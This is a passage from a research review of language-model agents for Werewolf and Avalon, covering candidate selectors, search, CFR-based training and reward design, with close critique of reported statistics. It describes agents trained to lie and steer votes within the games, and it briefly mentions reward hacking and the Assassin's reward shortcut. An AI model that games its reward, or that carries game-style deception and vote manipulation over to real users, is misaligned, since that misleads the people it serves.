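Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, built an agent for this track with gpt-5.6-luna. They describe two earlier systems, one where agents bid for the next turn and one where a separate scheduler decides whether to speak. Both systems decide before the agent has generated a particular statement. The new agent first generates possible statements, then decides whether any of them is worth saying.

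After a new message or ten seconds of silence, the model writes one quick reaction and three more considered ideas, and scores each from 1 to 5 on how much it deserves saying now. The score reflects relevance, timing, usefulness to the team and the risk of revealing secrets. If another player has addressed the agent, it always replies with its best idea. If nobody in particular should speak next, the best idea needs a score of at least 4.0, and interrupting someone else's turn requires 4.3. When no idea passes, the agent may still use the quick reaction.

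Hand-written rules cover some situations here too. The seer reports its results at the start of each day, and every agent announces its vote in its last message.

In one sample game, a werewolf called George breaks a silence with an idea rated 4.4. He asks another player to explain again why she trusts the seer who accused him. But a third player had asked George a direct question 0.2 seconds earlier, so he seems to ignore it.

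Ten people watched 60 games replayed in real time. Half the games used this agent, and half used a simpler one that considered only whose turn it was and spoke 30% of the time when anyone could speak. The new agent had higher average ratings on all six measures of dialogue quality, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four people said the simpler agent felt more natural, three chose the new one and three had no preference.

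The viewers' main complaint about the new agent was that players failed to answer questions. Tanaka and colleagues think the delay is responsible, since each trigger requires five model calls, compared with two in the simpler version. They also point out that their method changes what the agents say as well as when, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing. The ratings covered dialogue quality rather than playing strength.

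### Proposing candidates and training a selector

Xu, Yu and colleagues instead used a small trained network to choose the action. They first published the method in October 2023 and revised it for a 2024 conference. Their agent uses the deduction module to assess the other players, then prompts gpt-3.5-turbo for three candidate actions.

The agent uses one prompt to generate several candidate votes or night actions that follow different strategies. It generates candidate statements one at a time, each strategically different from those before it, because this produced better and more varied speech. Xu, Yu and colleagues tried two to five candidates and measured how much each new one differed in meaning from the closest earlier one. The fourth and fifth added little, and sometimes they can't add anything. For example, two werewolves facing three good players have only three possible victims.

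Varied candidates let the agent make riskier plays. In one game where no other player had claimed to be the seer, a werewolf claimed the role and said it had found player 4, an innocent player, to be a werewolf. It was the last to speak, so nobody could contradict it before the vote.

To prepare the selector's input, an embedding model converts the game state, including the deductions, into one vector, and each candidate with its reasoning into another. A further vector describes the player's own number and role. A self-attention network, which lets each vector influence the others, turns these into an output vector $h_s$ for the state and $h_i$ for each candidate. Leaving out a scaling constant, the probability of choosing candidate $i$ is

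$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{h_s \cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_s \cdot h_j}}$$

If the three products $h_s \cdot h_i$ were 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8, the selector would choose the candidates with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. This sampling lets it vary its play, which a fixed rule can't do. The network doesn't receive the order of the candidates, so the language model can't influence the choice by listing a particular candidate first. But the selector can only choose from what the model proposes, so if all three candidates are bad, the agent makes a bad move.

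### Training against different styles

Reinforcement learning trains the selector by making choices more likely if they lead to rewards. Each player gains 100 points for winning and loses 100 for losing. Smaller rewards and penalties for individual actions speed up learning. A player on the good side gains 1 point for voting against a werewolf and loses 1 for voting against a teammate. A seer gains 2 for finding a werewolf, and a doctor gains 5 for a successful save.

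These smaller rewards depend on the true roles, unlike the scores in the 2023 experience pool. Statements receive no direct reward, so the selector learns their value only from the votes and results that follow.

A selector trained only against itself might learn strategies that fail against other players. Each training game therefore has four players that use the current selector and three drawn from its earlier versions and a pool of fixed agents with prompted styles. The fixed werewolves include a quiet follower, an active player who poses as a villager and an aggressive accuser. Some of the fixed good players hide their roles, some reveal important information quickly, and others have no special instructions.

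### What changed in play

On the first night, werewolves played by the plain model often killed players 0 and 1 and seldom killed players 4, 5 and 6. Player numbers are unrelated to roles, and a doctor who knew of this habit could exploit it by protecting player 0. With the selector, the werewolves spread their kills about evenly.

The doctor's behaviour changed in the opposite direction. With the selector, it protected itself on the first night 94% of the time. For the plain model, the 2023 version of the paper gives 62% and the 2024 version gives 38%. These add up to 100%, so one may be a mistake, but both are below 94%.

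The doctor's best first move is to protect itself. If the werewolves choose at random among the five good players, this blocks the kill 20% of the time. Protecting one of the other six players at random blocks it with probability 4/6 × 1/5, or about 13%, because two of the six are werewolves. Being predictable does no harm on this move, since the werewolves don't yet know which player is the doctor.

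With the selector, villagers also seldom abstained when two players claimed to be the seer, and they voted for the werewolf more often than for the real seer. The plain model often abstained in this situation because it wasn't sure which claimant was lying. The training rewards encourage voting. Abstaining earns nothing, while a correct vote earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so voting has the higher expected reward whenever the villager is more likely to be right than wrong.

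### The tournament and the games with people

In the tournament between agents, with 100 games per pairing, the selector agent had the best results on both sides. It had an advantage over rivals such as ReCon and the ReAct baseline, which had never practised the game. Most of this advantage probably came from choosing better moves. Unpredictable play could help only against opponents that had already learned some habits in training, because the rivals didn't learn the selector agent's habits during the tournament.

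In the 2024 study, 140 of the 160 participants formed 20 teams of seven, and each team played 30 games. All seven people played in ten of the games, the selector agent replaced one of them in another ten, and the "pure LLM-based" agent replaced one in the other ten.

| Seventh player, with six people | Overall win rate |
|---|---|
| Another person | 52% |
| Agent with selector | 52% |
| Agent without selector | 42% |

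Each rate covers 200 games, half on each side. The 95% margin of error on a difference between two rates is about 10 points, so the selector's gain is at the edge of statistical significance. Despite the tie with people, the agent could be several points better or worse than a person. A gain of 10 points would still be impressive, since the agent was only one of seven players. Both agents had the deduction module, so it can't explain the gain.

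An experiment in the 2023 version of the paper tested whether people could learn to exploit the agents. Eighty people each played ten games in a row with six copies of one agent, and they learned everyone's role after each game. The next table shows how often the people won in the first five games and in the last five.

| Agent they played with | Villagers, games 1–5 | Villagers, games 6–10 | Werewolves, games 1–5 | Werewolves, games 6–10 |
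|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 22% | 32% | 58% | 68% |
| No selector | 30% | 42% | 66% | 76% |
| Varied candidates also removed | 28% | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Deduction also removed | 32% | 52% | 74% | 86% |

People's win rate against the full agent rose by 10 points on each side, although Xu, Yu and colleagues describe it as fairly even and contrast it with the rise against the reduced versions. Against the plainest version, it rose by 20 points on one side and 12 on the other, but each figure covers only 50 games, so the contrast may be due to chance. The full agent was also harder to beat in the first five games, before people had much time to learn its habits. This again suggests that better choices mattered more than unpredictability.

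The people also had copies of the same agent as teammates, so a weaker agent made both their teammates and their opponents worse. The table shows only the net effect.

### Adding up the parts

In the 2024 version, Xu, Yu and colleagues removed the selector, the varied candidates and the deduction module in turn, and had each reduced agent play against the full one.

| Version | Wins as villagers | Points lost | Wins as werewolves | Points lost |
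|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 30% | – | 70% | – |
| Selector removed | 23% | 7 | 61% | 9 |
| Varied candidates also removed | 22% | 1 | 61% | 0 |
| Deduction also removed | 16% | 6 | 54% | 7 |

The full scaffold adds 14 points for villagers (7 + 1 + 6) and 16 for werewolves (9 + 0 + 7), nearly all of it from the selector and the deduction module. Generating three candidates added at most 1 point when the language model chose among them itself. The timing agent by Tanaka and colleagues resembles that setup, because the same model writes and scores the ideas.

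The order of removal affects how the total divides between the parts. If Xu, Yu and colleagues had removed the varied candidates first, the villagers' win rate would have fallen from 30% to 22%. Removing the selector afterwards would have changed nothing, because a selector with only one candidate has no choice to make. The table would then have shown 8 points for the candidates and 0 for the selector. Averaging the two orders gives 4.5 points to the candidates and 3.5 to the selector, but it makes more sense to treat them as a pair worth 8 points to villagers and 9 to werewolves.

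The deduction module's measured contribution also depends on the order in which components were removed. An agent that already had no selector lost 6 or 7 points when the module was removed. The module may contribute more to the full agent, since the selector uses the deductions as an input. Reducing each deduction to only a role guess lowered the full agent's results by 7 and 8 points, about as much as removing the whole module did for the agent without a selector.

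If each rate is based on 100 games, the 95% margin on a difference is about 12 or 13 points, so the total losses of 14 and 16 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but the loss at any single step could be. The 2023 experiment makes the pattern more credible. Over all ten games, removing the selector raised people's win rates by 9 points as villagers and 8 as werewolves, and removing deduction raised them by 7 and 5. Removing the varied candidates lowered their win rate as villagers by 1 point and raised it as werewolves by 4.

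In another ablation, an agent without the selector won 22% of its games as villagers and 61% as werewolves. Using the selector only for votes and night actions raised these figures to 28% and 66%, and using it for statements too raised them to 30% and 70%. Villagers gained mostly from better votes and night actions, while for werewolves better statements mattered almost as much. Xu, Yu and colleagues suggest this is because villagers can simply be honest, whereas werewolves have to invent something convincing. The differences are again too small to be certain.

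### The same selector with other models

The selector works with text from any language model, so Xu, Yu and colleagues trained it with gpt-3.5-turbo and then attached it to other models without retraining it. These agents played 100 games against the original full agent. The win rates are probably for the villager side, since werewolves usually win much more often in this game.

| Model proposing the moves | Model chooses | Selector chooses |
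|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23% | 35% |
| LLaMA-7B | 14% | 19% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 11% | 21% |

The selector helped all three models, though only the gains for GPT-4 and ChatGLM-6B come close to their margins of error. The 2023 version reports similar figures, with GPT-4 rising from 25% to 36%. If these are villager rates, GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo both won 23% without the selector, so a stronger model alone apparently did not improve the choice of moves.

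The selector's skill is more closely tied to the game. Adding the seven-player selector to agents raised their win rates from 18% to 23% in six-player Werewolf and from 27% to 30% in eight-player Werewolf, though both gains could be due to chance. Xu, Yu and colleagues expect it to need retraining if the rules change significantly, such as to different winning conditions.

### A fixed menu of moves

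One rival in the tournament imitated Cicero, an agent that Meta built in 2022 for the board game Diplomacy. Cicero chooses an action first and then writes messages that fit it. In the Werewolf version, a trained policy picks one of 13 moves: do nothing, target one of the seven players, claim one of four roles, or keep its role hidden. The language model then writes a statement or takes an action to match.

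A fixed menu of 13 moves makes training simpler because the options never change, and it doesn't depend on the model to generate a good move. But the moves are very broad. If other players accuse a werewolf's partner, the werewolf can defend the partner, avoid the subject or join the accusation, and none of the 13 moves reliably produces any of these responses. A seer who wants to reveal its role and name a werewolf needs two moves at once.

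A fixed set of options suits Diplomacy better because the board game already defines the possible actions. Xu, Yu and colleagues attribute their agent's better results to the finer-grained options it generates during play. Latent strategies are a later attempt to derive a fixed set of options from the statements themselves.

A weakness of choosing one candidate at a time is that the selector doesn't plan its lies in advance. Some of the selector agent's werewolves claimed to be the doctor on the first day, then said on the second that they had learned nothing during the night. The selector can avoid such contradictions if another candidate fits the earlier lie.

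### Searching ahead with written strategies

Programs for chess and Go plan by simulating future moves, but nobody can search through every sentence a player might say. *Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) therefore searches only over the formal moves in Avalon, such as proposing a team or voting. Like Cicero, the agent chooses its move before it speaks, and the language model then writes speech to support that move. For example, if the agent plans to approve a team, it tries to persuade others to approve it too.

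A search can't simulate every game to the end, so it needs a way to judge unfinished positions. In *Strategist*, the language model writes this judgement as a Python function, which takes the state of the game and estimates each player's chance of winning. The function then improves through self-play:

1. The program has different functions play against one another and records their win rates.
2. It finds positions where a function's estimate was furthest from the result of the search.
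3. The language model reads descriptions of those positions and suggests improvements, which go into a queue.
4. The program picks an idea and an existing function, and the model rewrites the function to include the idea.

To pick an idea, the program balances past success against the need to try new ones:

$$\text{UCB} = \bar{z} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{total}}}{N_{\text{idea}}}}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average improvement the idea has produced, $N_{\text{idea}}$ is how often the program has tried it, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of tries across all ideas, and $c$ controls how much the program explores. If an idea has helped once, the program can therefore test it again on other functions.

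During a game, the language model first reads the discussion and estimates how likely each player is to be evil and to be Merlin. The search samples possible role assignments from these beliefs and simulates what could happen next. It combines the function's estimate $\hat{Q}$ of a move's value with the average result $Q_{\text{sim}}$ of $N$ simulations:

$$Q = \frac{N\,Q_{\text{sim}} + \alpha\,\hat{Q}}{N + \alpha}$$

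Suppose the function estimates that a team has a 60% chance of leading to victory, but nine simulations average 40%. With $\alpha = 1$, the combined estimate is (9 × 0.4 + 0.6)/10 = 42%. The function's estimate matters less as the program runs more simulations.

The agent also improves a guide for speaking, a worksheet of questions that the model answers before each statement, such as which players it suspects and what subtle remark would cast doubt on them. The agent tests a guide for Merlin by having simulated players read the resulting statement and rate how likely the speaker is to be Merlin and how likely the speaker is to be evil. The guide's score depends on the worse of the two results, because Merlin has to hide his role from the Assassin without making his own side suspect him.

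This gives the agent a form of second-order perspective-taking that it has tested on simulated listeners before the game. The method raised the Merlin guide's score by 0.88 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.62 for the next best revision method. The original guide scored −0.875, so the improved one reached only about the middle of the scale.

### How *Strategist* played

Light and colleagues compared their agent with two prompting methods and two kinds of reinforcement learning in Avalon.

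| Rival | Rival's win rate | *Strategist*'s win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| ReCon | 38.9% | 61.1% |
| Training in the style of AlphaGo | 30% | 38% |
| Training in the style of DeepRole | 33% | 44% |

The result against ReAct is weak evidence of any advantage, given its reported uncertainty of 2.5 points either way. *Strategist* also wrote about three times as much text per round. The lead over ReCon is clearer, despite its larger uncertainty of 5.5 points. ReCon did worse than the much simpler ReAct baseline against the same opponent, but Light and colleagues' adaptation, which asks the agent to contemplate recursively, may not reproduce all of ReCon's steps.

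The last two rows compare ways of learning to judge positions and don't test speech. AlphaGo played Go, and DeepRole is a 2019 agent that plays Avalon without talking and outperforms people, according to Xu, Yu and colleagues. In this test, their training methods had the same 160 practice games as *Strategist*, which is very few for training a neural network from scratch. Light and colleagues found that these methods improved with more practice. The comparison shows that a language model can write a useful function from little experience, but not that its function would beat a fully trained network.

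They also warn that results vary a lot between runs of their method. A strategy's results in Avalon depend on five other players, so a good idea can look bad after a few unlucky games.

Ten people then played a total of 30 games of six-player Avalon, each person alone among five *Strategist* agents. The people won 36.7% of the time and the agents 33.3%. Light and colleagues describe this as comparable performance, although elsewhere in the paper they claim that the agent won more often than people. The margin of error on the difference is about 21 percentage points, so the agents could be much better or much worse than the participants.

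Both rates are also surprisingly low. Four of the six players are good, so two thirds of the players win when good wins, and one third win when evil wins. The win rate averaged over all six players is therefore at least 33.3%, and it is that low only if evil wins every game. Either the evil side won almost all 30 games, in which case a player's result depended mainly on the role they drew, or the agents' rate leaves out some of the agents. The standard error of the agents' rate fits about 60 results, but five agents in 30 games would produce 150.

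The participants rated the agents better than people at concealment and at adapting to human play, but worse at reasoning, deduction and cooperation. The voting records were consistent with the concealment rating. People's approval votes differed noticeably by role, which gave other players clues, while the agents voted much the same way in every role. When playing Merlin, the agents also varied how often they voted correctly, so their votes revealed less about what they knew.

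Light and colleagues call this strategic randomisation, but the agent doesn't calculate how often to vote each way. It takes the move with the highest estimated value, so its votes must vary because of chance in the language model's output and in the search, or because positions differ. A player who is bad at telling good teams from evil ones would also vote similarly in most roles, and the participants rated the agents' deduction below that of people. But Merlin knows who is evil from the start, so his uninformative votes are better evidence of concealment, though they also deprive the good side of guidance.

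## Training the model for the game

The selector agent learned which move to choose, but the language model that proposed the moves was not trained. Other groups have relied more on training, either of a separate network that does the reasoning or of the language model itself.

### A separate reasoning module

*Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent for nine-player Werewolf. Its language model only reads and writes, while a separate network, the Thinker, works out the roles and makes the decisions.

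The Listener component prompts the language model to summarise each speech in fewer than 200 words, then convert the summary into a table with a row for each player and a column for each attribute, such as a role or a past action. The table records the speaker's claims, whether or not they are true. The Thinker takes these tables and the state of the game as input and outputs an action. When it is the agent's turn to speak, the Thinker fills in another such table with the claims to make, for example that the witch should report last night's rescue. The Presenter component then prompts the language model to write a speech that matches this table. The Listener converts the speech back into a table, and if the two tables disagree, the program requests another speech. After too many failures, it uses a speech generated by rules.

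Wu and colleagues recorded about 18,800 games on a Chinese Werewolf platform, with some 6,000 hours of speech, and first trained the Thinker to imitate the players' actions and claims. They then improved it through self-play. In each game, about three of the nine players used the newest version and the others used versions drawn from the 500 most recent, which kept the network from adapting to a single opponent. The werewolf network needed five times as many updates as the good side's because it had to learn to talk like a player on the good side.

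In one test of about 600 games, the program randomly assigned one of five agents to each of the nine seats. The table gives each agent's win rate across both sides.

| Model that reads and writes | Without the Thinker | With the Thinker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4 | 42.5% | 46.3% |
| ChatGLM-6B, fine-tuned on the human games | – | 45.9% |

The Thinker added 12 points to GPT-3.5 and about 4 to GPT-4, though chance could produce a gain of around 4. All three models did about equally well with the Thinker, although one had only 6 billion parameters. The Thinker seems to have supplied a skill that GPT-4 already had in part and GPT-3.5 mostly lacked. Each agent had random teammates, so the gains would probably be larger if a whole team used the Thinker.

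Wu and colleagues also had the agents vote as villagers in 300 recorded human games. The Thinker came closest to the accuracy of the human villagers, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 identified werewolves at about the rate expected by chance. The GPT models also tended to get worse at identifying roles from one day to the next, while the Thinker got better, apparently because it had learned to use the evidence in the additional speeches.

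Thirteen people then played 200 games, each with one person and eight agents. The people won 40.5% of the time, compared with 46.9% and 45.3% for the two kinds of agent. The human figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so these results don't suggest that people were better, but a player's result in such a game depends mostly on the other eight players. The people noticed that the werewolves tended to vote as a group.

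The weak point of the design is that the table leaves out anything that doesn't fit its columns, such as the argument behind an accusation, so the Thinker never receives it.

### Making moves out of statements

Latent space policy optimisation, or LSPO, derives its categories from what the model says and then trains the model on the result. Xu, Gu and colleagues tested it on seven-player Werewolf with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each round of training has three steps:

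1. The model plays 1,000 games against itself and writes three different candidates whenever it has to speak. An embedding model converts every candidate into a vector, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups nearby vectors into clusters, separately for each role. Each cluster is a latent strategy.
2. The program treats each cluster as a single move, which gives a reduced game with a short list of options, and a game solver works out how often each role should use each one.
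3. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce statements from the clusters that the solver favours. The next round starts with the new model and one more cluster per role.

Votes and night actions need no clusters because the rules already limit them to a short list.

The solver chooses among only a few broad latent strategies. Werewolves start with three and every other role with two, and by the third round werewolves have five and the other roles four. These clusters are probably too broad to separate an accusation against player 3 from one against player 5. The solver can therefore learn that a seer should accuse somebody now, but the language model still chooses whom to accuse in the speech.

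### Regret, with an example

The solver uses counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the method behind the strongest poker programs. It plays the reduced game against itself many times and keeps a running total, called regret, for each move at each decision point. The total shows how much better or worse the player would have done by always making that move there:

$$R_t(a) = R_{t-1}(a) + \left[\,U_t(a) - \bar{U}_t\,\right]$$

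Here $R_t(a)$ is the regret of move $a$ after round $t$. The player's expected payoff in that round is $U_t(a)$ if it makes move $a$ and everything else stays the same, and $\bar{U}_t$ if it follows its current mixture of moves.

In the next round, the player chooses each move with a probability $\sigma_{t+1}(a)$ that is proportional to its regret, ignoring negative values:

$$\sigma_{t+1}(a) = \frac{\max(0, R_t(a))}{\sum_{a'} \max(0, R_t(a'))}$$

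If no move has positive regret, it chooses at random.

Suppose the seer has accused a werewolf, who can either claim to be the seer too or deny the accusation. In this invented example, the werewolf starts by choosing each move half the time, and the payoff is its chance of winning. At first, claiming wins 60% of the time and denying wins 20%. After the villagers learn to distrust rival seers, the payoff falls to 30% for claiming and rises to 50% for denying.

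| Round | Chance of claiming | Payoff of claiming | Payoff of denying | Regret of claiming | Regret of denying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

In round 1, the werewolf's even mix of claiming and denying earns 0.4 on average, so the regret total for claiming rises by 0.2 and the total for denying falls by 0.2. The werewolf switches entirely to claiming. Once the villagers adapt, denying would earn 0.2 more per round than claiming, so the two totals are equal after round 3. The werewolf then goes back to choosing each move half the time. The villagers update their totals in the same way, so neither side can rely on the other repeating itself. This directly addresses the action bias of plain language models.

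Even the reduced game has too many positions to visit, so Xu, Gu and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the regrets. They search only a few moves ahead, then play each game out with the current strategies. The payoffs are 300 points for a win and −300 for a loss, with smaller amounts for events such as a villager's correct or incorrect vote.

CFR's average strategy is proven to approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The proof doesn't cover Werewolf, which has seven players and teammates who know different things. Any evidence that the solver's strategies are close to optimal therefore has to come from results.

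Fine-tuning uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The replies come from the three candidates for each turn, and the paper describes the preferred one as the one whose cluster has lower regret. Under the paper's own formula that would be backwards, since a high total regret marks a move that the player should have made more often. The paper may be using "regret" in the everyday sense of what a player would feel after making the move. In either case, the stated aim is to bring the model's statements into line with the solver's strategy.

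### How much LSPO improved play

The agents from each round played 100 games on each side against the agent from the final round.

| Round | Wins as werewolves | Wins as village | Accuracy of the village in naming werewolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 ± 0.13 | 0.18 ± 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.63 ± 0.09 | 0.23 ± 0.12 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.73 ± 0.11 | 0.27 ± 0.11 | 0.72 |

Every figure rises in every round. With 100 games per condition, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the werewolves' total gain of 19 points exceeds it but the village's gain of 9 does not. The agent also played against itself in both training and testing, so part of the improvement may be familiarity with one style of play.

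The strategies also became more varied. Early on, the seer either kept quiet about its role or revealed it and shared its results. By the third round, in one cluster of strategies, the seer asked every villager to vote for the same strong suspect, which is useful because a split vote can save a werewolf.

An ablation tests whether the fine-tuning was necessary. The reduced version still solves the game and picks a latent strategy, but keeps the strategy in the scaffold by showing a model that hasn't been fine-tuned some earlier statements from the chosen cluster and asking for a similar one. It won 25% of its games as the village and 63% as werewolves, compared with 30% and 70% for an agent after one round of fine-tuning. These differences are well within the error for 100 games. Fine-tuning may have helped a little, but the agent achieved most of its performance without it.

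LSPO's lead over older agents is also uncertain. Against the final LSPO agent, the selector agent by Xu, Yu and colleagues won 0.47 of its games across both sides (0.69 as werewolves and 0.25 as the village). LSPO scored 0.50 in the same comparison, as expected for an agent playing itself. The reported errors are 0.10 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap almost completely. In the same test, ReCon did no better overall than the ReAct baseline.

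### Expert games and mixed opponents

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (*Multi-agent KTO*, 2025) dropped the separate strategic layer and trained the language model to reason, speak and vote by itself. Their agent, MaKTO, uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and plays nine-player Werewolf with a seer, a witch and a guard.

Seventeen experienced players first played 331 games and wrote down the reason for every action, speech and vote. The model learned to imitate these records, along with strategy guides and explanations of Werewolf jargon. It then played many games in a mixed pool that included GPT-4o, Claude, other fine-tuned models and an agent with the same design as the Thinker. The program picked out good and bad individual moves from these games. For example, poisoning a werewolf counts as good, and a speech counts as bad if the other players then vote the speaker out. GPT-4o also checked speeches for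 false statements about the game.

The final step trains the model on those labels with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). DPO needs two replies to the same prompt, but KTO can learn from a single reply marked good or bad. This suits a live game, where each player says only one thing at a given moment.

In each tournament game, one agent controlled all six good players and another controlled the three werewolves. Each pair of agents played 50 games on each side. Ye and colleagues then replaced the guard with a hunter, a role absent from MaKTO's training.

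| Agent | Average win rate, game with guard | Average win rate, game with hunter |
|---|---|---|
| MaKTO | 61.0% | 56.3% |
| Same model, expert games only | 54.6% | 50.7% |
| Thinker-style agent | 55.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.1% | 51.6% |

Further training with KTO added about 6 points in both games, but MaKTO's win rate against GPT-4o fell from 65% with the guard to 46% with the hunter. The opponents in the two columns differ slightly, which may affect the averages but not this direct comparison. Ye and colleagues call MaKTO's performance with the hunter exceptional. A more cautious reading is that MaKTO kept its advantage over the version trained only on expert games but lost its advantage over a general model. The Thinker-style agent fared worse, since its policy no longer worked at all with the hunter.

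The model seems to have learned to identify roles from the expert games rather than from the later play. On 51 held-out expert games, the Qwen model's F1 score for identifying werewolves rose from 0.552 before training to 0.734 after imitation, and was still 0.734 after KTO. The human players scored 0.742. KTO may have improved voting a little, from 71.1% to 73.8% correct, but the difference is too small to be sure of with 484 votes.

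Two ablations with a 14-billion-parameter version tested the choice of training data. The model's average win rate was 48% when it learned only from games against itself and 53% when it learned from games in the mixed pool. Changing the labels had a larger effect. The model averaged 46% when every move by a winning side was labelled good and every move by a losing side bad, and 54.5% when moves were labelled one by one. Before either kind of training, it averaged 50% in the same tournament, so learning from wins and losses alone did not help and may have made it slightly worse.

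MaKTO also played 20 games against teams of experienced people and won 12, 7 of 10 as werewolves and 5 of 10 as the good side. This result is consistent with MaKTO being anything from somewhat weaker than the people to much stronger. More persuasive evidence of general skill comes from 260 games in which seats were assigned at random among the models, so MaKTO often had unfamiliar teammates. It had the highest rating there too.

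### Rewards for winning

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely which rewards help a model learn. The study uses open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and several hidden-role games.

Their training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model plays a group of games from the same or a similar starting point. For each game, the program subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation:

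$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{R_g - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

Training then makes the text from games with a positive $\hat{A}_g$ more likely and the text from the others less likely. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the model wins one game in four, $\hat{A}_g$ is about +1.7 for the winning game and −0.6 for each lost game. Everything the model wrote in the winning game becomes more likely, including any vote against its own teammate. If the model wins or loses all four games, it learns nothing from them.

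In the experiments with this reward, the trained model played one seat in a random role, and fixed pretrained models played the others. The results were unstable. The average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 in Avalon and stayed roughly flat in One Night Werewolf. In Werewolf, it reached 0.88 at one point but finished at about 0.38. The best result was about 0.63 in Secret Hitler, where players elect governments and pass policies, which creates a public record of who supported what.

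A single trained player has limited control over whether its side wins, and its chances depend on its role. A good policy can therefore receive less reward than a bad one over dozens of games. The 2023 experience pool had the same problem when it gave every response from a winning side nearly the same score.

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a reward at the end of the conversation but divides it more carefully. One model plays every participant. The algorithm first estimates how much each turn contributed to the result, then how much each token contributed within that turn. Jiang and colleagues tried this in Werewolf and in two-person role-play. They still ran into reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without playing as intended, and had to filter out low-quality turns.

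### Rewards for reading other players

Zhang and colleagues had more success when they rewarded the model for identifying hidden roles. The model reads part of a game and identifies which side each player is on, or who the werewolves are. The program checks the answer against the actual roles, so the reward no longer depends on what other players do next. The table also includes the influence experiments described below, with gains measured from the first 20 training steps to the last 20.

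| Model | Naming sides in Avalon | Naming werewolves | Steering votes | Steering team approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.46 → 0.65 | +11.8 points | +21.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.65 | +3.2 points | +12.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.33 → 0.44 | +2.1 points | +10.6 points |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.50 | +5.8 points | +18.1 points |
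| DeepSeek-7B | Placeholder | 0.29 → 0.38 | +28.7 points | +16.3 points |

The manuscript itself lacks the Avalon result. It marks the DeepSeek curve as a placeholder until a stable run finishes, and reports that in early runs the model became less accurate on good players as it found more of the evil ones.

That trade-off makes the other Avalon figures harder to judge. In a six-player game, a model that calls everyone good is right about four players, or 67%. If the scores are plain accuracy in a game of that size, only Qwen2.5-7B clearly beat 67%, and the other three models ended just slightly above it. The Werewolf results are more convincing because a model can't score well there without correctly identifying werewolves.

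With training, Qwen2.5-7B improved most in the later rounds. Its accuracy in Avalon rose from 0.58 to 0.71 on the first quest and from 0.41 to 0.80 on the third. In Werewolf, its F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. Before training, the model did worse as evidence accumulated, as the GPT models did in the Thinker experiment, and training reversed this. These results come from one run, but four other runs of the Werewolf task with different random seeds also showed improvements, of 15 to 36 points.

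### The Assassin's shortcut

Zhang and colleagues trained an Avalon player with a win-or-lose reward, keeping it in the same role for every game. They tried this with the Assassin, Merlin, a loyal servant and a minion, and only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily.

Correctly guessing who Merlin is earns the Assassin the full reward even if the good side has won the quests, so the reward trains the model specifically to identify Merlin. Merlin's reward doesn't depend on a single decision in this way, because he has to guide his team, vote sensibly and stay hidden for the entire game.

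The Assassin's messages also became much shorter. It began agreeing briefly with whatever the others proposed and focused on the final guess. This is a reasonable way to earn the reward, but it isn't all-round skill at Avalon, because an Assassin who barely speaks does little to make quests fail and gives its evil teammate no help in the discussion.

### Rewards for influence

Influence is harder to reward because it depends on how other players react. In the vote-steering experiment, the trained model plays the Minion in One Night Werewolf. The Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf survives the vote. The model picks an innocent player as its target and earns a reward if the others vote for that player.

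The gains in hitting the chosen target ranged from 2 points for Qwen3-4B to 29 for DeepSeek-7B. Across four runs with the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, they ranged from 7 to 26. The larger Qwen2.5-14B gained less than the 7B model.

Since the Minion chooses its own target, it could raise this score by picking a player the others already suspect, without persuading anybody. The win rates suggest that the stronger models did more than that. After training, the werewolf side's win rate rose by 48 percentage points with DeepSeek-7B, about 17 with Qwen2.5-7B, and between 4 and 6 with the remaining models.

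The team-approval experiment in Avalon isolates persuasion better. The other players first vote on a proposed team without hearing from the trained model. The model then makes one statement for or against the team, and they vote again. The reward depends on the final result and on how many votes moved in the intended direction. All five models improved, by 11 to 21 points, and some did so without writing longer messages. The task is also easier, since the model argues only about one team that has already been proposed and gets feedback immediately.

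### Training a whole side

Zhang and colleagues finally combined these rewards in full games. One model controlled every player on a side, with each copy seeing only its own role's information, and fixed pretrained models controlled the other side. The reward was

$$R = \lambda_{\text{read}}R_{\text{read}} + \lambda_{\text{inf}}R_{\text{inf}} + \lambda_{\text{aux}}R_{\text{aux}} - \lambda_{\text{fmt}}P_{\text{fmt}} - \lambda_{\text{leak}}P_{\text{leak}}$$

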